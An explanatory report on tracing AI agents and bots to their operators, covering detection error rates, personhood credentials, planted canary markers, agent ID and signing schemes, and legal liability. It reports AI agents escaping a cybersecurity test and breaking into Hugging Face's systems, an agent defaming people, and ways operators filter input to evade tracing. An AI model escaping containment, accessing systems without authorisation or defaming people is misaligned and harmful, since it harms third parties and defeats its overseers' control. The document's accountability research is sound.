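The 23 million figure counts views that Reddit prevented, not spam that users saw. Reddit removes four accounts for every post it stops. It checks for suspicious signals at sign-up, so it can remove some accounts before they post anything. The fall in exposure is the most encouraging number for users, but Reddit can only count the spam it eventually recognises, and none of these figures shows how many real people it flagged by mistake.

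### What a good detector gets wrong

An invented example shows why those mistakes matter. Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 accounts, 2 per cent of which are hidden bots. Its detector catches 90 per cent of the bots and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the humans.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden bots | 18,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Humans | 9,800 | 970,200 | 980,000 |
| All accounts | 27,800 | 972,200 | 1,000,000 |

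About 35 per cent of the flagged accounts belong to humans. The detector is wrong about only one human in a hundred, but there are 49 times as many humans as bots. In general:

share of flagged accounts that are human = *h* × *f* ÷ (*h* × *f* + *b* × *c*)

Here *h* is the number of humans, *f* is the share of them that the detector wrongly flags, *b* is the number of bots, and *c* is the share of bots it catches. If only 0.2 per cent of accounts were hidden bots, the same detector would flag 1,800 bots and 9,980 humans, so about 85 per cent of the flagged accounts would be human. Reducing false alarms lowers the human share a lot. With 2 per cent bots and one false alarm per thousand humans, it falls to about 5 per cent.

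In the first example, a platform that banned every flagged account would ban 9,800 people. Asking flagged accounts to complete a quick check is much kinder, and it takes 27,800 checks instead of a million. This is a good argument for Reddit's approach. However, the platform would not check the 2,000 bots the detector missed, and some of the 18,000 it caught will pass because their operators will complete the check on a phone.

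### One credential for each human

Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, proposed a stronger kind of proof. An issuer would give each person at most one credential, which they could use on many sites without revealing their identity or letting the sites link their activity. *Personhood Credentials* (2025), a later paper on designing such systems for their users, names the user, the issuer and the online service as the parties involved, and discusses a version based on iris scans.

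Suppose the radio forum requires a credential of this kind. In a typical design, a new member would get one and use it as follows:

1. She visits an issuer, which scans her iris and checks that the same iris isn't already enrolled.
2. Her phone stores a secret number, and the issuer adds a matching entry to its list of valid credentials.
3. When she joins the forum, her phone sends a zero-knowledge proof. This is a mathematical method of showing that something is true without revealing the information behind it. Here it shows that her secret matches an entry on the list, but not which one.
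4. Her phone also sends a code calculated from her secret and the forum's name.

The code can be written as:

code = *F*(secret, name of site)

*F* is a function that always gives the same result for the same inputs, but nobody can feasibly work out the inputs from the result. If she tries to open a second account on the forum, her phone produces the same code and the forum notices. On another site it produces a different code, so the two sites can't compare codes to find out that they share a member. The forum never receives her name or her iris scan.

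This would make blocks last longer. An engineer whose agent had defamed someone could no longer return with a new email address, because the forum would recognise his code. But a limit of one account per person would clash with rules like Wikipedia's, which require a bot to have a separate account. A platform could let each person have one ordinary account and register labelled bots under the same code.

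People could cheat in several ways. If the forum accepts credentials from two issuers, someone could get a credential from each. People could also buy, borrow or steal credentials. A dishonest issuer could create credentials for people who don't exist, and the privacy protections would make these hard for a forum to spot.

### Anonymity, exclusion and borrowed accounts

Several Reddit users responded to Huffman's announcement by saying they would leave if the site ever made ID checks mandatory, however well designed. Their worry is reasonable, because people discuss illnesses, abusive partners and employers under pseudonyms, and a leak connecting those posts to their names could do more harm than a bot. Personhood credentials offer much better protection than sending a passport to every forum, but users still have to trust the issuer to handle the iris scan properly, and they can't change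 their irises if the scan leaks.

Some humans will also fail a check. They may have no suitable phone, live far from an iris scanner or have an eye condition that prevents a scan. If 5 per cent of people couldn't pass, checking all 980,000 humans in the example would shut out 49,000. Checking only flagged accounts would shut out 490, but even they would each need a way to reach a member of staff. One Reddit user said she lost her Instagram account after the company mistook it for a bot, and couldn't get it back even after sending in videos of herself.

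Reddit also plans to treat users' reports as signals, including comments that accuse an account of being a bot. PPC Land reports fears that hostile groups could use this to force checks on people with unpopular views. Reddit could reduce the risk by requiring some technical evidence before a check, however many users accuse the account.

The hardest problem is people who lend or sell a verified account. A regular check doesn't prevent this, because the lender can pass it again whenever the operator asks, but it does make large operations more expensive. A thousand new Reddit accounts cost about $93 at the price Novaknown found. If each account needed a different person's credential, and those people charged $10 each, the operator would have to find a thousand willing people and pay them $10,000 in total.

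That would put off many spammers, but an operator with a single agent needs only one credential and can use their own. MJ Rathbun and TomWikiAssist each caused harm as one agent with one operator. People may also lend a credential for honest reasons, such as letting an agent post under their verified account while they are at work. A platform that forbids this has to find another way to tell whether the owner or the agent wrote a post.

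### A verified human can still be unknown

Suppose the engineer joins the radio forum with a valid credential but a throwaway email address, and his agent defames the seller. The forum can now be fairly confident that one real person enrolled for the credential behind the account, and it can ban that person permanently. It still can't give the seller the engineer's name or address, or make the engineer explain what the agent had read.

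The issuer may not be able to help the seller either. If the system works as intended, the issuer can't match the forum's code to a person on its list, even if it kept everyone's names. This stops companies from tracking people across the internet, but it also keeps the seller from finding the operator.

A borrowed credential would make things worse, because tracing it leads at best to the person who lent it. That could be a student who lent an account for $10 and has never seen the agent's instructions. The student may deserve some blame, but can't switch the agent off.

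A passkey check on the day of the attack could have confirmed within seconds that MJ Rathbun had a human operator, but nobody needed a credential to establish that. Shambaugh would still have had to wait six days for the operator to come forward. To find an operator who stays silent, investigators need something that links the agent's actions to that person, such as an identifier on the agent's requests or a model provider's account records.

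## Can a bot's action be traced to its operator?

Attribution means linking a bot's observed action to its operator. When the bot is an AI agent, the platform has the harmful post, and the model provider has the account billed for the model. Tracing the post to the operator therefore requires matching it to one of the many sessions the provider handles at the same time.

The usual methods don't trace an agent to its operator. Chocron and colleagues note that an internet address leads at best to a hosting company. An agent's timing or vocabulary can reveal that it is an agent, but not which of a provider's millions of accounts runs it. A court can order a provider to hand over records, but investigators first need to know which provider to ask and roughly which session they are looking for. What an agent says about itself isn't enough either. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on the legal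 identity of AI agents, warns against assuming that Anthropic sent an agent just because it calls itself Claude.

### Two investigations of one break-in

In July 2026, Hugging Face and OpenAI spent several days investigating the same break-in without knowing it. Starting on 8 July, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test got out onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems.

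Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes a detailed log of the intruder's actions, with more than 17,000 events. The company used it to reconstruct the timeline and work out which credentials the intruder had touched. It first tried to analyse the log with leading hosted models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the attack commands it submitted, so it ran an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own machines. The company concluded that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, but it didn't know which model drove the agents or whether that model was hosted or open-weight, so it didn't know which provider to call.

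OpenAI had the rest of the evidence. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's own data. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in the company's research systems two days later. Nothing in the alert pointed to Hugging Face. Investigators traced the activity to a cybersecurity test, and then to an account on an outside storage service where the agents had been leaving files.

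On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among those files and contacted the company. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to its own incident, and that its investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. By then, Hugging Face had already stopped the activity on its systems and begun containment, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its public announcement the next day.

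A shared credential alone would have been weak evidence, because the agents had found some of their credentials in public, where another attacker could have found them too. The server name and storage account made the link much stronger.

Connecting the two investigations still took a week from the end of the intrusion, even though the conditions were unusually good. Both companies had security staff and detailed logs. OpenAI was both the operator and the model provider, so it didn't need to work out which customer was responsible. If an ordinary customer had run the agents from its own machines, the provider might never have received the alert that started OpenAI's investigation.

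The credentials were useful because they were distinctive strings that happened to appear in both companies' records. Chocron and colleagues propose putting such strings in records deliberately.

### Planting a marker

Their method uses a marker, which they call a canary: distinctive content that an investigator places where the agent will read it. An agent that relies on a hosted model normally has to send what it reads to the provider, so the marker ends up in the provider's logs. Suppose the engineer's agent has falsely accused the seller on the radio forum, and he signed up with an email address he never reads. Tracing him would go roughly like this:

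1. The seller reports the agent to an authority that has registered with model providers in advance, such as a police force. The authority considers whether the operator is likely to be trying to avoid being traced.
2. The authority makes up a marker, such as a random reference code, and the forum's moderator includes it in a reply to the agent. They record when the agent reads the reply.
3. The authority sends the marker and the time to every participating provider, because it doesn't know whose model the agent uses.
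4. Each provider searches the text that customers sent to its models around that time.
5. A match leads to a session, and the session leads to an account. The provider can warn or suspend the account holder, or give the account details to the authority if the law allows it.

Because the time window is narrow, the provider doesn't have to search everything it has ever stored. The method also works without advance registration of agents or co-operation from the operator.

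The investigator has to know where the agent will look next. This is easy on the radio forum, which the agent checks every half hour, but harder when an agent moves from one victim to another. Chocron and colleagues suggest leaving markers in places the agent is likely to visit and setting an alert to go off when it reads one, but they haven't fully tested this.

A forum that shuts the agent out completely may lose the chance to trace it. It would be better to hide the accusation and stop the account from posting, but let it keep reading for a few hours. This protects the seller while the agent picks up the marker.

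A perfect match shows only that a session read the marker. If the moderator's reply is public, another member may paste the whole thread into a chatbot for a summary, which would put the same marker in an innocent person's session. Sending the marker privately to the agent's account avoids most of this problem. The provider can also check whether the matching account produced the accusation at about two that morning, if it still has the record. Finding the accusation there would be much stronger evidence than the marker alone.

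### Exact text or meaning

The reference code is an exact-text marker, so a provider can find it with an ordinary text search. The code can be long enough that it almost never appears by chance. This should be enough in the engineer's case, because he has no reason to alter what his agent reads before the model sees it.

An operator trying to hide may have another program filter or reword incoming text, which can destroy a code. For these cases, Chocron and colleagues use meaning-based markers. In a conversation, the marker might be a habit of speech or a topic the other person keeps bringing up. On a web page, it might be the kind of site the page appears to be. The provider needs a classifier, a program trained to recognise such patterns, because there is no fixed string to search for.

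Meaning-based markers, such as frequent rhetorical questions, survive rewording better, but they also occur naturally in many innocent customers' conversations. The investigator therefore plants several markers, chosen at random from a larger set, and the provider counts a session as a match only if it finds enough of them.

The researchers also try to use markers that the agent needs for its task. An operator could hide a marked file name from the agent by using a program to remove every file name from its input, but the agent could then no longer navigate the files. The operator doesn't know which details are markers, and removing every detail that might be one could ruin the agent's work.

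An example in the paper shows how the numbers favour the investigator. The set contains 50 possible markers, the investigator secretly plants 25, and the provider needs to find 18. If the operator strips out 8 of the 50, tracing fails only if all 8 happen to be among the 25 planted:

chance of evasion = C(25, 8) ÷ C(50, 8) ≈ 0.2%

Here C(*n*, *r*) is the number of ways to choose *r* items from *n*. The paper gives 0.38 per cent because it uses an approximation. The calculation assumes that the operator removes a few markers and leaves the rest intact. A program that rewrites everything could damage them all, so tests are a better guide than the formula.

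### How well did it work?

Chocron and colleagues tested the method on conversations written by a language model, 10,000 real web pages from a public archive, and hacking exercises on 15 purpose-built websites. The conversations covered 21 harmless situations, such as customer support, and 21 harmful ones, such as scams and harassment. Each purpose-built website had a hidden code that an agent had to find.

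Exact-text markers had a detection rate of about 100 per cent and almost no false matches in conversations that reached the model unchanged. After a second model reworded the messages, the detection rate fell to about 20 per cent. An appendix gives a survival rate nearer 60 per cent, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but both figures are too low to rely on a single marker.

Even without an uncooperative operator, codes hidden in a web page can be lost, because many agents clean up the page before passing it to the model. Codes in the visible text survived at least 60 per cent of the time under the harshest clean-up the researchers tried. A moderator should therefore put the code in the visible text of the message.

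The table gives results for meaning-based markers.

| Test | Markers needed for a match | Found, text unchanged | Found, text rewritten | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 7 of 20 | About 100% | Over 97% | About 1% |
| Web pages | 3 of 5 | Nearly 100% | 82% | None in about 7,000 |
| Hacking exercises | 5 of 7 | 100% | 84–97% | 3.8% |

The lower figure for the hacking exercises comes from a test in which the rewriting program had the full list of possible markers, but no record of which ones the investigators had planted. The researchers chose the detector's sensitivity for that test after seeing the results, so the figure probably overstates the detector's performance slightly.

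Forum threads, the setting closest to the radio forum, were harder to identify. They are longer than chats, so more of the markers turn up by accident. Keeping wrong matches to about 1 per cent required a threshold of 13 of 20 markers, which caught only about 73 per cent of the marked threads.

The hacking exercises also tested whether removing markers harms the agent's performance. When a filter tried to strip out every suspicious string, the agent's success rate fell from 51 per cent (23 of 45 attempts) to 9 per cent (4 of 45). The agent used a fairly small model, and a stronger one might cope better with damaged input. The harm was less clear with meaning-based markers, because success rates varied between versions of the test even when no program was rewriting anything.

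Unlike a scam agent, which has to follow what its victim is saying, an agent that exists only to insult people may not need accurate input. It can ignore every reply, and if it doesn't read anything, there is no input in which to place a marker.

The researchers played the role of the provider, and their speed tests covered 2,000 to 13,000 sessions. Searching text in the numerical form that models use was about twice as fast as searching ordinary characters, and providers can also divide the work among many machines. Searching a million sessions for an exact code therefore seems feasible, but this is an extrapolation to 77 times the size of the largest test. Meaning-based markers take more computing resources because the provider has to run a classifier on each session or store some of the model's internal data for a while.

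### How many innocent sessions would match?

Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 sessions in the time window, and each marker appears by chance in 5 per cent of them. If the markers are independent and all of them must match:

expected false matches = sessions × (chance of one match)^(number of markers)

With three markers, the provider would expect 1,000,000 × 0.05³ = 125 false matches. With six, it would expect 1,000,000 × 0.05⁶ ≈ 0.016, or about one false match in 64 such searches.

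A shorter time window also reduces false matches. If the million sessions are spread evenly over an hour and the investigator knows the right minute, the provider has to search only about 17,000 of them. Three markers would then give about two false matches instead of 125.

A provider that insists on finding every marker will miss more of the sessions responsible, particularly after rewriting. Chocron and colleagues measured this in a larger test with 180,000 marked conversations. They planted nine markers, each of which matched 0.5 per cent of unmarked conversations, and used a rewriting program that had the list of possible markers.

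| Markers needed, of nine | Marked conversations found | Expected false matches per million, if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92% | About 880 |
| 4 | 47% | About 0.08 |

The detection rates are the researchers' results, and the last column assumes independence, as in the example above. That assumption is the weak point, because someone who writes formally may also cite authorities and explain procedures at length. Three matches may therefore reflect a single personality type and not be independent evidence.

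The assumption failed badly in the forum test. The researchers had set each marker to match about 1 per cent of unmarked threads. If the markers had been independent, the chance of 13 or more matching by accident would have been less than one in a billion billion, but it happened in about 1 per cent of threads. The markers must have tended to appear together, or matched far more often than intended, or both.

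At the 1 per cent false-match rate measured for conversations, a million sessions would produce about 10,000 false matches. The web test produced no false matches in about 7,000 pages, but a test of that size can't rule out a rate of around 1 in 2,300, or about 430 per million.

The researchers expect a provider to rank the sessions by how well they match and have staff review a short list, rather than ban everyone who matches. This is sensible, but the staff would read the private conversations of customers who had done nothing wrong. Sending the agent a random code privately avoids most of this intrusion, so investigators should try that first unless they have good reason to think the operator is filtering the agent's input.

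### Identifying agents in advance

Finding an operator would be easier if the agent had carried identification, as Alan Chan and colleagues proposed in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024). An ID would belong to a particular instance of a system, such as one chat session, and would link to information about it, such as whom to contact if it malfunctions. The company that deploys the system could issue the ID. If the radio forum had received one with the agent's first post, the moderator could have used it to report the accusation that night.

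An ID of this kind doesn't necessarily show that a person allowed the agent to do something. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (Tobin South and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by building on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards that let people log in to one site with an account from another. The agent would carry signed digital tokens that identify the user and the agent and record what the user has allowed it to do. A forum could then check that the engineer had authorised the agent to answer questions about radios. If the agent did something else, the tokens would help show that it had exceeded its permission.

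A third method, Web Bot Auth, signs the requests that an agent sends to websites. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes how it works. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes the matching public key at a web address. Each request carries a signature made with the private key and a link to that address. The website fetches the public key and checks the signature. Another bot can copy the agent's name but can't produce a new valid signature without the private key.

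This would have helped Wikimedia recognise OpenAI's traffic if OpenAI had signed it. It wouldn't necessarily help the seller. Meunier and Major write that a valid signature "says nothing about who operates the Agent". Signers publish their own keys, and a signer with a bad reputation can move to a new address. If a company signs the requests of all its customers' agents, the signature identifies the company, and someone still has to search its account records to find the customer.

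By default, the signature covers the website's name and the signer's address but not the text being sent, so it may not cover the post that led to a complaint. Anyone who intercepts a signed request can reuse the signature on the same site until it expires, and the draft recommends an expiry of no more than 24 hours. A signer can add a digest, a short code calculated from the text, but the draft doesn't require it. A forum that wants to prove who sent a particular post should ask signers to include one.

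| Method | What it proves | Who issues it | Use by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent ID | Which instance of a system acted, if the issuer is reliable | The company that deploys the agent | A research proposal |
| Authenticated delegation | That an identified user gave the agent certain permissions | A login service and the user | A research proposal, built on widely used login standards |
| Web Bot Auth | That the holder of a published key signed the request | The signer | A draft standard, already in some use |
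| Planted marker | That a provider's customer sent the marked text to a model | An investigator, with a search by the provider | Tested by researchers |

Web Bot Auth is the furthest along. It began as a draft by Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google, who last revised it on 18 August 2026. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, has since taken it over and replaced their version with its own. The group's September draft is still a work in progress, but it mentions agents that already send signatures in an older format. Akamai, which delivers and protects websites for other companies, checks the signatures and lets its customers decide whether to allow, delay, challenge or block the bots that send them.

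All three forms of advance identification work only if an operator or company is willing to use them. A forum that rejects unsigned bot requests still has to work out which unsigned requests come from bots. Planted markers are useful because they don't need the operator's help.

### Where the trail breaks

A marker can't identify an operator who runs the model on their own computer, because no provider has a log to search. Chocron and colleagues leave this case out of their study. They argue that even sophisticated attackers often use hosted models because those are more capable. That is plausible for complicated hacking, but an agent doesn't need the best model to defame a radio dealer. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones, and that people can run and modify them without the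 developer's oversight.

Many people use open-weight models through a hosting service, which can search its logs like any other provider. If the model runs on a home computer, investigators have to rely on the forum's sign-up details, which may be false, and its network records, which may lead to a proxy.

An operator who uses several providers, as MJ Rathbun's did, splits the record among them. One provider's model may process the marker while another's generates the accusation. Sending the request to every provider may let investigators find the account that processed the marker, but that account's records may not contain the harmful text. The researchers leave combining results from several accounts or providers to future work.

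The account may also belong to a company between the model provider and the bot's operator. If a business builds a customer-service agent with HubSpot's software and OpenAI's model, a search of OpenAI's records may lead to HubSpot rather than to the business. Investigators would then need HubSpot to have kept its own logs and be willing to search them for the customer.

Stolen accounts can send investigators to the wrong person. In the Hugging Face case, the storage account that helped connect the two investigations belonged to an uninvolved third party whose credential was publicly exposed. OpenAI found that its agents had used four such accounts on four services during the incident. They used one as a relay and another for storage, and only read data from the other two.

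The same can happen at a model provider if an agent runs on a stolen access key. The provider can still disable the key, which stops the agent for a while and protects the key's owner from further charges. But before treating the owner as the agent's operator, the provider should check where the requests came from and whether they fit the owner's normal use.

Tracing a bot to the right account may still lead to someone who did nothing malicious. Chocron and colleagues give the example of a web page whose hidden instructions hijack an agent. The agent's operator is still the right person to contact, because they can stop it and look at its logs. But a marker in the agent's input won't identify the attacker who wrote the instructions.

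A match is therefore a good reason for a provider to contact an account holder and, if the harm continues, to pause the agent. It shouldn't be enough for a public accusation or a permanent ban. The provider should first look for the harmful act itself in the account's records and give the account holder a chance to explain.

### Who may ask for a name?

Chocron and colleagues' protocol would let only registered authorities ask a provider whose agent accused the seller, so she couldn't make the request herself. Every request would leave an auditable record, and the provider would review the case before revealing anyone's identity.

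These restrictions inconvenience the seller, but a tracing service open to everyone would be dangerous. A company could use it to find out who runs an agent that criticises its products, and an abusive former partner could use it to find someone who posts through an agent under a pseudonym. Anyone who can reply on a forum can plant a marker, so the provider has to supply the main protection.

The protocol also assumes that the provider is honest and won't warn the operator about an investigation. The provider has good legal and reputational reasons to behave, but if it reports finding nothing, an outsider can't easily tell whether it searched carefully. The assumption is weakest when the provider is also the operator. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the day it found the credentials, but the owner of DseWiki was still waiting to hear from OpenAI after the company publicly confirmed that the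 agents were its own. An independent auditor with access to the logs would be useful in such cases.

The seller can get much of what she needs without learning the engineer's name. Once the provider has found his account, it can suspend the agent and forward her complaint to the address on his bill, which he is more likely to read than the throwaway one. He can then explain what happened and retract the accusation. If he ignores the message, the provider can keep the agent suspended, but he could move it to another provider or to a model on his own computer. To make him pay for the damage, she would have to find out who he is and take him to court.

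## Who is liable in law?

To make the engineer pay, the seller on the radio forum has to persuade a court that he committed a legal wrong against her. She can't sue the agent. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) explains that American law treats an AI system as property, so anyone it harms has to sue a person or a company, much as someone bitten by a dog sues its owner. She could sue the engineer, the forum, the model provider or the maker of the agent software.

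Liability depends heavily on where the plaintiff sues. Several of the early lawsuits about AI agents are in California, where many of the companies have their headquarters, and courts elsewhere may reach a different result on the same facts.

### The operator's own fault

An employer normally has to pay for wrongs that employees commit at work, even if the employer was careful. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that an employer is liable in this way only if the employee committed a tort, meaning a civil wrong. An agent has no legal duties to break, so it commits no tort for which the seller could hold its operator liable under this rule. A court could pretend that the agent was human and ask whether a human would have committed a tort. The institute doubts that this would work well, because the comparison can hide important differences between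 people and AI systems.

The seller's safer course is to show that the engineer himself did something wrong. In a negligence claim, she would have to prove that he owed her a duty of care, that he was careless, and that his carelessness caused her a kind of damage the law compensates. The American judge Learned Hand suggested a rough test for carelessness in 1947. A person should take a precaution if:

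cost of the precaution < chance of the harm × size of the harm

Suppose the agent has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $20,000 of damage, an expected loss of $200. Reading every post would take the engineer five minutes a day, or about 30 hours a year. At $20 an hour, that costs roughly $600, which is more than the expected loss, so the test wouldn't require it. But if he set the agent to hold back only posts about named people, and it wrote one such post a week, checking them would cost about $87 a year. He should do that, provided the setting works. Juries ask whether a cheap precaution was available, though they don't do this arithmetic.

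Negligence law is better suited to injuries and property damage than to volunteers' lost time. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), a related case about interference with property, California's Supreme Court rejected Intel's claim against a former employee who had sent mass emails to thousands of its staff, because the emails hadn't damaged or slowed Intel's computers and the time staff spent reading them didn't count as damage. A maintainer who has to review thirty useless pull requests would have the same problem. Wikimedia would have a better claim over its May outage if it could prove how much of the load came from OpenAI's agents.

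The natural claim for a false accusation is defamation. In the United States, a private person generally has to show that the defendant communicated a false and damaging statement of fact to someone else and was at least careless about whether it was true. The seller could argue that letting an agent write about real people with nobody checking was careless.

Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), public figures have also had to prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or had serious doubts about it. An operator who never read the post had no such knowledge or doubts. Courts can hold someone liable for deliberately avoiding the truth, but not for an ordinary failure to check. The law therefore gives operators a rather bad incentive to read less of what their bots post, because this makes it harder for a politician to win.

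English defamation law is stricter because the claimant doesn't have to prove that the author was careless, though she must still show that the statement caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to her reputation.

An operator is more likely to be liable once somebody complains. In *Hellar v. Bianco* (1952), a California court held that a bar owner could be liable for a defamatory message that a stranger wrote on the toilet wall, if the owner knew about it and didn't remove it within a reasonable time. By analogy, an operator who leaves an agent's accusation online after reading a complaint may be publishing it himself. MJ Rathbun's operator would have struggled to answer this argument.

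### When the agent chose to break in

Intent is hardest to prove in cases of unauthorised access. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who "intentionally" access a computer without authorisation, and California's equivalent covers people who do so "knowingly" or cause someone else's computer to be accessed.

*How to Count AIs*, by the law professors Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, opens with an invented case. A man taps "Yes" when an AI app offers to speed up his home internet. The app starts seventeen copies of itself, which consult other companies' agents. Three months later the FBI comes to his door because his home has been using a defence contractor's network. Some agent had found a weakness and entered a default password. The agents that searched for networks no longer exist, and nobody claims the agent that approved the connection.

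The man intended to get faster internet. Prosecutors will struggle to prove that he intentionally entered the contractor's network unless they can show that he knew how the agents were getting it. An agent's reasoning may describe the break-in as deliberate, but that is evidence of what he knew only if he read it. Better evidence would be an instruction to use any network available, an earlier warning that he ignored, or a decision to keep the connection after learning where it came from.

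### What AB 316 leaves to prove

California's Assembly Bill 316 took effect on 1 January 2026. Under it, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff cannot argue in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

The law doesn't create a new right to sue or make anyone automatically liable. The seller would still have to prove that the accusation was false, that the engineer was at fault and that his conduct led to the publication. The engineer could argue that nobody could have foreseen the post, that something else caused it, or that another party shared the blame.

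AB 316 forbids the defence "the agent decided to do it" but allows "I had no reason to expect an agent to do that". The two are fairly hard to separate, since an operator may use much the same evidence for both. The law is most useful against the claim that an agent's decision breaks the causal link between the operator's carelessness and the harm. It is little help to a claimant who can't show any carelessness.

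### The forum that hosts the post

In the United States, the forum's main protection is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. It prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that the protection continues even after the website learns that a post is defamatory. The forum might remove the post if the seller complains, but it wouldn't normally be liable for ignoring her.

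Section 230 was written for human users, and it applies only to information that another "person or entity" was at least partly responsible for creating. An agent isn't a person and probably isn't an entity, but the forum can point instead to the engineer who set the agent running or to the company whose model generated the words. If the seller argued that nobody else provided the post, the argument would therefore be weak.

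The engineer might invoke Section 230 himself, because it protects users as well as websites. He could argue that the model provider wrote the accusation and he merely passed it on. But he chose the agent's instructions and gave it the account, so a court could easily find that he helped create the post. If courts accepted his argument, operators could escape most defamation claims by using somebody else's model.

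A platform's legal position changes if it supplies the bot, as X does with its chatbot Grok, which replies to users in public. Section 230 probably doesn't protect a platform that generates the text, because the platform is at least partly responsible for creating it. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested as much at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, though the court didn't decide the point.

European Union law gives hosts a more conditional exemption. A host isn't liable for a user's illegal post if it doesn't know about the post and removes it quickly after finding out. The seller's notice under the Digital Services Act therefore matters much more than a complaint to an American forum. The exemption doesn't cover a user who acts under the host's authority or control, so a forum would struggle to rely on it for its own agent. A forum that loses the exemption is liable only if it committed a wrong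 under national defamation law.

The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the hosting exemption in December 2025. It held that a website carrying an anonymous advertisement that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services couldn't use the exemption to avoid its duties under data protection law. The ruling may give some people harmed by agents another legal route, but it concerned especially sensitive personal data, so it is unclear how far it helps someone accused of, for example, selling stolen radios.

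### The model provider and the software's maker

The provider's model produced the accusation, but a defamation claim against the provider would be hard to win. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. OpenAI had warned users about errors, the journalist hadn't believed the claim, and Walters hadn't shown that the company was at fault or that he had suffered damage.

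Some of those reasons wouldn't apply on the radio forum. Members would see no warning from the model provider, and some might believe the accusation. But the seller would still have to show that the provider was at fault, and all the provider did was process one request among millions.

Product liability looks more promising at first, because a claimant can sometimes win without proving carelessness. She has to show the product was defective, for instance because the maker could reasonably have chosen a safer design. She could criticise the standard OpenClaw setup, in which the agent runs scheduled checks and is invited to rewrite its own personality file. A safer default would keep posts as drafts until the operator had tested the agent.

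She would face several obstacles. The traditional American rules cover physical goods, although in May 2025 a federal court in Florida let a product liability claim proceed over the design of Character.AI's chatbot app after a teenager's suicide. The bigger problem is that product liability normally compensates for injury and damaged property, not a ruined reputation. The maker could also blame the engineer's changes to the settings. The bot's open-source licence probably disclaims responsibility, but the disclaimer does not bind the seller, who never accepted the licence.

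The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly covers software, including AI. It covers death, injury, property damage and the loss of data that the victim doesn't use professionally. It therefore suits a claim about an agent that destroys someone's family photographs much better than a claim about one that insults someone. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a product it sells can be liable for the software's defects.

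### The lawsuit over Hugging Face

One lawsuit tests liability when the operator, the model provider and the software's maker are the same company. On 29 September 2026, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit law group, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over its agents' July break-in at Hugging Face. LASST accuses OpenAI's employees or officers of causing the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). Wilful blindness means deliberately avoiding facts that one strongly suspects.

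Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes a lawsuit in which the nonprofit LASST argues that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law, and that AB 316 stops the company from blaming its agents. LASST sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which private plaintiffs as well as prosecutors can use.

The allegations about timing are the most important evidence of knowledge. According to LASST, OpenAI ran the tests without the filters that normally stop its models from hacking. Agents found a way onto the internet by 26 May through an internal software tool. OpenAI took the compromised tool offline on 5 July and resumed testing two days later, before the break-in. If LASST can prove this, it will have shown that OpenAI's staff knew agents had misused an internal tool and carried on testing, but not that they knew the agents would enter Hugging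 Face's computers.

LASST also cites a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which found that some agents described their conduct in their reasoning as "out of scope and unethical". Like the reasoning in the home internet case, this helps to prove OpenAI's knowledge only if someone at OpenAI saw it in time.

LASST's standing may be a more immediate problem. A private plaintiff under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property. LASST says its staff diverted "dozens of hours" from other projects to brief regulators and the public. This argument has some support, because in 2023 California's Supreme Court let a doctors' association sue an insurer after the association's staff spent 200 to 250 hours responding to the insurer's policy. OpenAI could reply that LASST exists to brief people about AI incidents. It could also argue that AB 316 concerns harm to the plaintiff,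 and that its agents harmed Hugging Face, not LASST.

Hugging Face would be a more natural plaintiff than LASST, and it could ask for damages. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told WIRED that the group sued because Hugging Face hadn't. LASST wants an injunction that would, among other things, bar OpenAI from "knowingly" accessing other people's computers through its agents. Even if LASST wins, there could be another dispute after the next break-in over whether OpenAI acted knowingly.

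OpenAI acknowledged that the breach was serious but called the lawsuit "completely without merit". On 12 November, four other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX under the same unfair competition law, with Whitmer among their lawyers. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents that include a false report to Philadelphia's police. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the nonprofits want a judge to freeze development of the most advanced models, a much broader request than LASST's. Neither lawsuit had produced a reported ruling by mid-November.

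### What senators proposed

The day after LASST sued, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on attacks by AI agents. Its chairman, the Republican Josh Hawley, wanted a simple rule: "if you break it, you pay for it" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

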